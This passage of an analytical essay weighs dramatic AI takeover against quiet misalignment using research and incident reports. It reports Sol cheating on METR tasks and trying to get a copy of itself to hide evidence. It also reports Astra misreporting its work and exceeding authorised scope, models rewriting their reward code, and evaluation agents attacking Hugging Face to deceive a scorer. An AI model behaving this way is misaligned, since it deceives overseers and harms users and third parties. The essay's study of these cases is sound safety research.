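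METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task does not allow, instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate of Sol's ability depended on how it scored those attempts.

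| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure, about 24 times the lowest, would mean that Sol could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. The lowest puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of rival models and could not fully automate AI research.

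Sol was misaligned without refusing instructions or escaping: the people who set the tasks wanted solutions, and it cheated to get passing scores. If it did the same for a customer, the customer might receive software that passes its tests but fails in use. METR's figures do not show how often that happens, because they come from artificial tasks, and METR thought the wording of its instructions could also affect the rate of cheating.

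Sol's concealment of misbehaviour fits the idea of quiet misalignment less well. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Sol stayed on OpenAI's machines, but hiding evidence works against oversight, which the 2025 international report counted as active loss of control. A model may learn both task cheating and concealment from the same pressure to look successful, a possibility an evaluator would miss by treating the two as unrelated.

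METR was partly reassured. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these faults and was willing to report them, the company would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training might teach a model to leave out its intentions. But METR added that a much cleaner record in future models could make it more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen Sol reason about the test environment.

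A low count of detected incidents is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a developer finds 100 incidents a month with one model and five a month with its successor. The new model might misbehave less, or it might misbehave as often and hide 95% of it. METR wrote that an outside evaluation before release cannot tell which is true, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

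METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. Still, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR had concentrated much more on what Sol could do than on what it was inclined to do, explaining that it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. Critics of the rogue-AI picture could cite this as an example of concern about catastrophe determining what gets studied, but METR made the choice deliberately and still reported the cheating.

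### Consistent error and random error

The rogue-AI picture requires an AI that keeps pursuing the wrong goal over a long period. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how often current models fail in that consistent way and how often they fail at random. The researchers did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

They ran each question at least 30 times and split a model's error into two parts:

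Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent pattern.

In the version for programming tasks, if a model's code never passes a certain test, the error is 1, all of it bias, so error-incoherence is 0. If the code passes in 27 of 30 runs, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.9.

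Hägele and colleagues tested four models or model families current in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tasks covered difficult science questions, general knowledge, fixes to real software and the models' own attitudes, including to changes in their training objectives. Their most robust finding was that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more of its error is random. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time. This is hard to reconcile with a settled determination to resist shutdown, though it is one question put to one model.

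To check whether longer reasoning was just a sign of harder questions, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were considerably more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. The comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model produces it.

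Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

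Hägele and colleagues predicted that future AI failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training objectives.

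The strongest objections concerned the word "incoherence". A critic pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong and could pursue a goal very effectively. The critic also thought the results on model size leaned against the researchers' emphasis. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models became more consistent on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence inconsistent.

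The measure is also of little use for judging the pension adviser. On a single pass-or-fail question, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as in the example of 27 runs out of 30. An adviser that gives every customer a 4% chance of a bad recommendation would score 0.96, which makes its errors look almost entirely random. One that always fails the same 4% of customers and no others would score 0, yet both make 40,000 bad recommendations a month. Even the first could have a consistent bias, because a pass-or-fail score does not record whether the bad recommendations all favour plans that sound pleasant.

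Hägele and colleagues acknowledged that they had to use tasks with a well-defined correct answer, and they believed the objectives in those tasks contained no serious mistakes. They feared that when people train a model on the wrong objective, that mistake would come to account for most of the model's errors as it gets better at everything else. The adviser is in that position because it learned from customers' ratings. Their results therefore weaken the case for expecting an AI to rebel persistently, but not the case for worrying that one will flatter its users competently.

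### Safety research that only looks right

A flawed pension recommendation eventually costs somebody money, and a good accountant could find the mistake. In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth warned that people might not find mistakes in safety research done by AI until it was too late. Many people in the field hope that AI systems of roughly human ability will do the research needed to make superintelligence safe. AI control research supports this plan by developing safeguards that should work even if those systems are scheming, meaning that they deceive their operators and try to defeat the safeguards.

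In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argued that such research addresses a small part of the danger. He found estimates of 2% to 20% for successful scheming by early systems quite reasonable, but he expected most of the risk to come later, from a superintelligence that its builders wrongly believed they had aligned.

In what he called the median path to disaster, a laboratory asks its AI to solve the alignment problem, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers cannot safely test the solution on a superintelligence, and they have spent their careers on much weaker systems. They think they have succeeded, so they let the AI improve itself, and discover the mistake too late or not at all. In one variation, the AI flatters its supervisors by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, somebody correctly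 concludes that the AI isn't scheming, but its research is still wrong. Catastrophe could therefore follow even if a test for rebellion gave an accurate result.

A commenter asked whether people would know better by then, because if the same systems were solving long-standing puzzles in physics and making predictions that came true, they would clearly be capable of more than slop. Wentworth answered that an AI could do excellent work where results are easy to check and produce slop where they are not. He argued that when people train a system on a subject they cannot judge well, they reward whatever appeals to their predictable biases. Three months later, OpenAI's thumbs-up signal similarly rewarded flattery, though customers could at least see it happening.

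Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good". He accepted that the post described the main limitations of control, but it did not persuade him that control deserved less than, say, 20% of the effort on AI safety. He also thought that getting useful research out of a scheming AI was part of the field's job, although researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

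Shlegeris and Wentworth disagreed over whether users could catch an AI's lies by asking the same question twice. Shlegeris imagined an AI that occasionally lies when asked for a number that would take a person eight hours to work out. The user could ask again in different words and demand a justification each time. He thought that even a genius would have trouble inventing consistent explanations for the same wrong number. Wentworth answered that the typical lie would be a natural mistake that the model recognises and presents anyway, or a wrong answer that most human experts believe, so both versions of the question would produce the same error. Hägele and colleagues later found a statistical parallel. When they averaged many answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

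Another commenter made up numbers for Wentworth's two stages, with a 10% risk from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cuts the second risk to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth paying for. But in this model alignment spending raises the chance of survival by 18 times as much as control spending, which supports Wentworth's ranking. This result depends heavily on assuming that superintelligence is almost certain to be fatal.

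Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but not debated it. Wentworth expected scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. Neither offered a measurement that would settle the matter, and the slop story remains an argument rather than a finding. It still gives people who care only about takeover a reason to take quiet misalignment seriously, because the path Wentworth describes ends with a superintelligence that kills or permanently disempowers everyone.

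### A model that did more than it was allowed to

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Astra sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first, and it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope or on telling users about its work.

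The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up before a task is finished. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent cannot open one of the files. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may look for another copy. An agent that has learned to finish by any means may use a password it found in somebody's email. If training rewards finished reports and nobody checks how the agent got the figures, the third agent scores best.

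Astra falls between the pension adviser and the agent that copies itself onto rented machines. An agent that ignores the limits of its authority is hard to direct reliably, and the behaviour could become dangerous in a system with wide access. OpenAI was already investigating a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents. But the reports about Astra describe an agent that goes too far in carrying out its assignments, with no sign that it was protecting a separate goal. They also give no figures for how often it did this.

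METR had worried that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to hide misbehavior. Three months later, an OpenAI model looked worse than its predecessor in the company's tests, and OpenAI withheld it from the public. This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could still detect such faults, and that a fault short of rebellion could stop a commercially important launch.

### Are these ordinary defects?

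Programmers often release faulty software, and they usually find the fault, fix it and write down what went wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good report after a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". On this view, developers should test better for flattery and cheating, but calling them a neglected form of AI catastrophe is an exaggeration.

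In much of the evidence, people corrected the fault, or at least discounted it, without needing a theory about rogue machines. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the other numbers looked good. Its decision about Astra was consistent with that promise. METR caught Sol cheating and reported it.

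People can correct only the problems they notice, and these were unusually easy to notice. The flattery was sudden and obvious, and it reached hundreds of millions of people who could describe it to one another. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, and Astra's testers could compare what the model did with what the user had authorised. The slanted adviser is harder to detect because its advice sounds sensible, its reasoning may contain no sign of a motive, and it never does anything without permission.

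Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude faults that nobody noticed. They show that companies often fix the misalignment they find, but not what share of it they find. Random audits of systems already in use would give some idea of that share, especially if the auditors recorded which faults complaints had already revealed. If the audits rarely found anything new, Willison's comparison would look right.

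The delay matters as much as the eventual correction. At 10,000 extra bad decisions a month, a slant in the adviser leaves about 1,000 customers with a worse pension if the pension company finds it in three days, and 180,000 if it takes 18 months. The company could still restore the old version within a day, but it would have to find those 180,000 customers among the 720,000 who received bad advice in that time, most of whom would have received it from the old version too.

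## 2025–2026: Leaving the gradual cases out on purpose

The pension company could at least look for its customers and repay them. Some researchers think the possibility of repair is a good reason to study other dangers first. They knew about quiet misalignment and the slow handover of decisions, and deliberately left one or both out of their work on "loss of control". Critics who say the rogue-AI picture has made people overlook such cases need to answer these researchers' reasons.

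### Putting a price on losing control

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. Stix and colleagues wanted a definition that policymakers could act on. They feared that without one, officials would raise the alarm over minor faults and miss the early signs of a serious one.

The researchers started with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three tests to the passages in them. A passage had to explain in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. It had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which included the EU Code's and the very broad one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It also had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the outcome's cost in dollars. Forty scenarios passed the first two tests, and only 12 passed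 all three.

Stix and colleagues charted the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They compared stopping the harm to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, where the ones that have already fallen stay down.

Stix and colleagues divided the chart into three degrees. "Deviation", the mildest, covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and are easy to contain, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, including power cuts, engineered pandemics and a war. The other four end in human extinction, which is "strict" loss of control. They reserved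 the phrase "loss of control" for the two upper degrees, though they thought some deviations might be early warnings.

The chart contains less information than its two axes suggest, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. They found persistence too difficult to estimate separately, so all 12 points fall on a diagonal line. They argued that a harm that is harder to stop lasts longer and therefore costs more. That is reasonable for a blackout but works badly for quiet misalignment, which may do little damage in any one month and continue for years. Scenarios of this kind, in which severity and persistence differ, are first on their list of questions for future research.

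If the pension adviser's customers lose $1.2 billion a year, the case still counts as a deviation after twelve months. Two months later the losses reach the $1.4 billion cut-off and it no longer does, although the adviser has not changed. Stix and colleagues took the cut-off from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which used $1 billion for cyberattacks on data but $100 million for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. They chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation. The lower figure, adjusted the same way, would be about $140 million, which the losses would reach in six weeks.

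However, their definition also requires that a case be difficult to contain. The adviser never would be, however much money its customers lost, because its operators can switch it off in an afternoon. It would also take 25 years to match the cheapest scenario on the chart, which cost about $30 billion.

The ministry fell outside the study for a different reason. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope because of "its uncertain nature" and their method. They knew of the subject, since their 130 works include both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper. But their method required a price for each scenario, and it is hard to put a price on a vote that no longer influences a government. In the comfortable version of disempowerment, people get richer while they decide less and less, so a measure of economic damage would even record a gain. Extinction, by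 contrast, was the easiest outcome to price, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have distorted the chart slightly. They left open how to quantify disempowerment that doesn't end in extinction. The exclusion therefore reflects the limits of their method and is not evidence about the size of the risk.

Another finding from their review complicates the narrowing argument. Most of the 130 works described pandemics, wars and extinction without using the phrase "loss of control", probably because it is a fairly recent term for this kind of threat. The rogue-AI picture may still have influenced the writers, but the phrase itself can explain little of what they wrote.

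### Advice that needs no theory of motives

The rest of the playbook is broader than its definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies would let an AI system escape control, and how strong these would have to be. They therefore focused on three things an operator can decide without resolving that disagreement.

The first is the deployment context, which is where a system works and what job it does there. An AI that transliterates old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. The second is the system's affordances, the means of acting that its surroundings offer, such as an email account or the ability to run code. The third is its permissions, or what its operators authorise it to do with those means. A system might be allowed to read a social media site but not to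 post there.

Stix and colleagues advised operators to give a system only what its task requires, and to think through everything each new affordance would make possible. They wanted particular caution in critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research, and thought some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be off limits whatever the benefits.

Operators can follow this advice without deciding whether a system is plotting, confused or broken. The researchers thought a disaster could start with either misalignment or what they called pure malfunction, in which a system fails without pursuing any wrong goal. In their example of malfunction, some early language models, when asked about a rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. A glitch like that does little harm in a chatbot, but it could be disastrous in a system that runs a power grid.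 So the playbook's version of loss of control does not require a rebellious AI, even though it leaves out disempowerment.

The slow handover also reappears as a cause. Stix and colleagues described a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access that a single fault could lead to disaster. People may create this state by granting the system more and more permissions, because it is useful or because their rivals are doing the same. The ministry does this. A reviewer who followed the playbook would ask whether its software needs the power to rule on claims or only to draft rulings for an official, and she would ask before the experienced staff had retired, while the answer could still make a difference.

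The same recommendation does almost nothing about the pension adviser, because that system's only permission is to give advice, and it needs that permission to do its job. Restricting what a system may do protects well against harmful actions but poorly against bad judgement in the work people have asked it to do.

Stix and colleagues expected economic pressure to erode these limits. They argued that a society in a state of vulnerability would very probably suffer a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, and they called every deployment "a roll of the dice". The same is true of any risk that never falls to zero, so much depends on the odds, which they did not estimate. A 1% annual chance of disaster comes to about 63% over a century, compared with about 1% for an annual chance of 0.01%.

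### Nineteen studies of an AI that might resist

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues narrowed the subject further and explained why. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined how good the experimental evidence is. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extreme risks from AI.

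They began with a wide definition, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This definition might well cover the pension adviser. They then set aside delegated control, where an AI acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for a command. They also set aside the passive loss of control described in the 2025 international report, and systems that are unpredictable but don't pursue power. This left AI systems that gather resources, preserve themselves and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal, the danger Omohundro described in 2008.

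Uuk and colleagues focused on systems that resist correction because they thought this variant of loss of control had "the most severe and irreversible consequences". They considered such systems harder to recover from than ones that merely behave unpredictably. They acknowledged as a limitation of their study that they left out passive and delegated cases.

From published accounts of how an AI might escape control, they took eight properties that would help it do so:

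- agency, the ability to plan and act without supervision
- autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep the copies running
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but turns out to be wrong elsewhere
- persuasion
- reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly specified reward
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances
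- strategic deception

They then assessed 19 studies of these properties. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. A study rated "insufficient" on any criterion counted as speculative. A study rated mostly "proceed with caution" made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its results. Only studies rated mostly "reasonable" could support a stronger verdict.

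Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Replication was rated speculative because one study found evidence for it and the other found evidence against it. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, largely because the best study found that models did badly on tests of it. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely.

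Most of the weakness came from the experiments' artificial conditions. No study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its results would hold in the real world. Many of the deception experiments strongly steered the model, for example by telling it to pursue a goal at all costs or by making its situation very obvious. The researchers suspected that better evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available, since nobody can responsibly release a model to find out whether it would escape.

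The verdict also depends on how strict the raters are. When the researchers imagined a stricter rater, all six weakly plausible properties except strategic deception became speculative. With a more generous rater, agency and strategic deception became highly plausible. The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025, more than a year before the paper came out. Uuk and colleagues presented the result as a baseline for monitoring rather than an upper limit on the risk.

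Their verdict makes one common reason for leaving out gradual disempowerment look weaker. Stix and colleagues left it out as too uncertain, but on this evidence the dramatic kind of loss of control was also uncertain. Anyone who prefers to study the dramatic kind therefore needs another reason, such as its being more severe or easier to study. Uuk and colleagues said they chose it for its severity. They gave ease as a reason for a different choice, to focus on what models can do rather than what they tend to do, because there were more studies of the former.

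The paper cannot show whether the evidence for a rogue AI is better or worse than the evidence for quiet failures, because Uuk and colleagues omitted studies that did not explicitly discuss loss of control, however relevant. They would have excluded even an excellent trial that found doctors losing their skills through reliance on AI, unless it explicitly discussed loss of control.

Some of the evidence is still relevant to quiet misalignment. An AI can exploit a flawed reward, learn a slightly wrong goal or persuade people too well without seeking power, and the pension adviser may do all of these. In one experiment that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained models on tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their own reward, without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training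 did not eliminate it. Researchers worried about takeover and those worried about slanted pension advice would both want to know why the models did this.

### Two broader schemes

Other researchers tried to include the gradual cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) takes its approach from engineers who study accidents in complicated systems. These engineers describe a system as a loop in which a controller decides what to do, an actuator carries out the decision, and a sensor reports the result, which informs the next decision. An accident becomes possible when the system leaves its safe limits, and this can happen even if every part works as designed.

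In this scheme, control can fail in four ways: the controller doesn't act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late. The scheme suits both the escaping agent and the ministry. With the agent, an engineer presses the off switch an hour too late. At the ministry, the officials are the controller, their power to overturn rulings is the actuator, and appeals and spot checks are the sensor. As experienced staff retire, the checks find fewer mistakes and the officials stop overturning wrong rulings. This is the first kind of failure, and the explanation does not depend on the machine's goals.

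The team wanted a framework that could relate every kind of concern, from an AI that copies itself out of a laboratory to gradual disempowerment, but they worked out only one simple loop, in which people supervise a running system that contains AI. They postponed work on the managers and regulators above those people, the effects of AI systems on one another, and AI that helps the supervisors. Understanding the ministry would require at least the managers and the AI helpers, and Critch's Production Web consists almost entirely of interacting systems. The sample entry in the team's main table is a fairly familiar case, an AI with its own goals that obeys orders only when they do not get in its way, although their method could handle many others.

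Chin and colleagues went further. They define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and say it requires four things. People must be able to choose and change their goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to cope with obstacles. The parts of any system they use must also work toward roughly the same goals.

AI can damage any of the four. Courts may receive more fake evidence made with AI than they have the capacity to examine. A Dutch system wrongly flagged benefits applicants as possible frauds, so one part of the state worked against the purpose of the whole. Chin and colleagues also cited an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant.

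Most of the remedies are also for people. Chin and colleagues suggested regular time without AI, in which people could reconsider their goals, and a public education campaign like SunSmart, which has taught Australians about the dangers of sunlight since the 1980s. These measures could help the pension adviser's customers, but they would do little about an agent running on stolen servers.

Their most useful addition to the dispute is to insist that control always belongs to somebody. A government that uses AI to predict protests may gain control while its citizens lose it. Using "loss of control" without specifying whose control hides that difference, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state. But an official dividing a budget still needs a way to rank the many losses that their definition covers.

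### Something to rehearse

The legibility defence of the narrow definition is that officials should begin with the cases they can handle. An escape is an event that a law can define, testers can simulate, emergency teams can practise for, and companies can report by a deadline.

A laboratory can rehearse its response to a model's escape. In such an exercise, an alarm shows at nine in the morning that the model's weights are being copied to outside machines. Staff cancel the stolen credentials, call the company that owns the rented machines and notify the regulator. If the response takes seven hours, three of them spent looking for someone with the authority to shut down a server, the laboratory can fix that delay and try again next year. Nobody can run the same exercise for humanity's slow loss of influence, because it has no clear starting moment.

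A narrow definition also helps the people who read the reports find the serious cases. Suppose a regulator counts every failure to follow instructions as a loss of control and receives 10,000 reports a month, five of them serious. If her staff can investigate only 500 and can't tell in advance which are serious, they will usually miss all five. If a stricter definition cuts the total to 50 reports, including four of the serious ones, her staff can investigate them all. They miss one serious case but find four that they would probably have missed. Stix and colleagues had the danger of too many reports in mind when they warned against crying wolf.

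This is a good argument for giving emergencies their own threshold and procedure, but a weaker one for studying only emergencies, because the legibility of a risk depends partly on the work people have done on it. Officials could talk precisely about a model's ability to copy itself once researchers had broken it into steps and written tests for each step. The ministry could rehearse too, with a yearly reliance drill. If it caught 45 of 50 planted errors one year and 12 of 50 in a later year, the drop would be as easy to report as a break-in, and a legislator could write a threshold for it.

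The defence also assumes that a real loss of control will have a clear beginning. Stix and colleagues themselves doubted this, calling loss of control potentially a "creeping problem" in which people may find it hard to say when they lost control and the damage may come much later. An AI could accumulate resources for months before anything happens that a company would have to report. A regulator who waits for such an event could therefore miss the early stages of a takeover as well as the quiet failures.

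### How often can people undo the damage?

The other defence is that if some failures are permanent and others are not, people should work on the permanent ones first, because they can learn from the rest. This argument depends on how often people manage to recover, not on whether the rogue-AI picture describes the most common failure.

Take two invented risks over the same period. There is a 2% chance of an AI takeover, and a takeover is always permanent. There is a 10% chance of a serious quiet failure, and people never correct one in five of these. The chance of a permanent loss through each route is

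chance of the failure × share that people never correct.

Multiplying each failure's probability by the share that people never correct gives 2% × 1 = 2% for the takeover and 10% × 0.2 = 2% for the quiet failure. Somebody who cares only about permanent losses should therefore worry equally about both, although the quiet failure is five times as likely. The balance changes quickly as that share changes.

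| Share of quiet failures that people never correct | Chance of a permanent quiet loss | Compared with the 2% takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | A quarter as large |
| 10% | 1% | Half as large |
| 20% | 2% | Equal |
| 50% | 5% | Two and a half times as large |

So a person can fully accept the severity defence and still put the quiet failures first, if she thinks people will often fail to reverse them. When Uuk and colleagues remark that a resisting system is harder to recover from, they are in effect claiming that people would fail to reverse only a small share of the failures they left out. That is a sensible guess for a chatbot that flatters people, since OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days. But everyone could see that fault, and the paper doesn't estimate how often people would recover from the others.

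The share of such handovers that people never reverse may also rise over time. In the first year after a handover, the ministry could go back to human rulings within a week, because the staff who used to make them still work there. Fifteen years later, it would have to stop benefit payments while it trained new staff. If the share starts at 5% and climbs to 50%, the same problem grows from a quarter of the takeover risk to two and a half times that risk. By the time the problem is severe enough to deserve priority, it is much harder to fix. People who put permanent losses first therefore have a reason to work on gradual failures while they are still reversible.

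Not every AI rebellion would have permanent effects, either. People could eventually contain eight of the 12 scenarios priced in the Playbook. Published scenarios don't show how often each outcome would happen, but they do show that researchers don't imagine every loss of control as the end of humanity. An AI that escapes and gets caught may be less serious than a state whose officials no longer know how to govern. The severity defence supports prioritising takeover, but it supports prioritising escapes only to the extent that they make takeover more likely.

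The calculation leaves out several things that could move the result either way:

- It treats all permanent losses as equally bad. If a comfortable humanity that no longer decides anything is only half as bad as extinction, the quiet failures match the takeover when people never correct 40% of them.
- It ignores the harm from failures that people do correct. If each of these is 1% as bad as a permanent loss, they add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 2%. If each is 10% as bad, they add 0.8 points.
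- It treats the two risks as separate. The British officials who wrote the 2023 discussion paper expected people's handover of decisions to make it easier for AI systems to gain influence. If half of the takeover risk depends on such a handover, then preventing the handover would also cut the chance of takeover from 2% to 1%.

The size of a risk also does not determine how much good the next million dollars spent on it would do. In the example, halving the chance of takeover removes one percentage point of permanent risk. Better audits that cut the share of quiet failures left uncorrected from one in five to one in ten would also remove one point. If the audits cost a tenth as much, a government should buy them first, even if it regards takeover as the worst thing that could happen.

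### Do the dramatic warnings crowd out the rest?

Neither defence would reassure the critics much if warnings about rogue AI made people stop caring about other problems with AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this worry in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

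Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms in any case. This is good evidence against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased software.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about the narrowing argument. They tested harms that people already recognised and cared about. Quiet misalignment and gradual disempowerment are much less familiar, so there is less existing concern to keep attention on them. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines, whereas the critics worry mainly about specialists who write definitions and design tests and may have worked with the same picture of AI for years.

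A reader can finish an article more worried about extinction and just as worried about bias. But if a team has 20 working days to evaluate a model and spends 16 of them testing whether the model can copy itself, it has four left to test whether the model gives slanted advice. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people felt, so we can't infer from their results how an evaluator or a minister would divide limited time.

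A closer test would use people who make such decisions. Researchers could give evaluators the same description of a new model and ask them to divide 20 days among a list of possible tests, with half receiving the assignment under the heading "loss of control" and half under "misalignment". A second experiment could compare the effects of a short story about an escaped agent with those of one about the ministry. If the heading or the story shifted several days away from the audit of the model's advice, the critics would have direct evidence for the second premise of their argument. If neither made much difference, they would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the neglect.

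## July–November 2026: What the agent break-ins showed about the word "rogue"

Until the summer of 2026, both sides argued mostly from stories, laboratory tests and legal definitions. Then AI agents that were supposed to be taking tests broke into real companies' systems, and newspapers called them "rogue".

An incident of this kind can have three explanations, and more than one may apply, but only the first fits the picture of a rogue AI well. The agents may have defied their operators, resisting attempts to direct or stop them. They may have pursued an assigned task too eagerly, using means that nobody had allowed. Or the operators may have made a mistake, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

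### An exam with impossible questions

In July OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

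They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had disrupted METR's measurements in June.

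Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task without using the specified flaw. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they set out to deceive it and looked to Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

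The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting what they already had.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
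| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that many agents could use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

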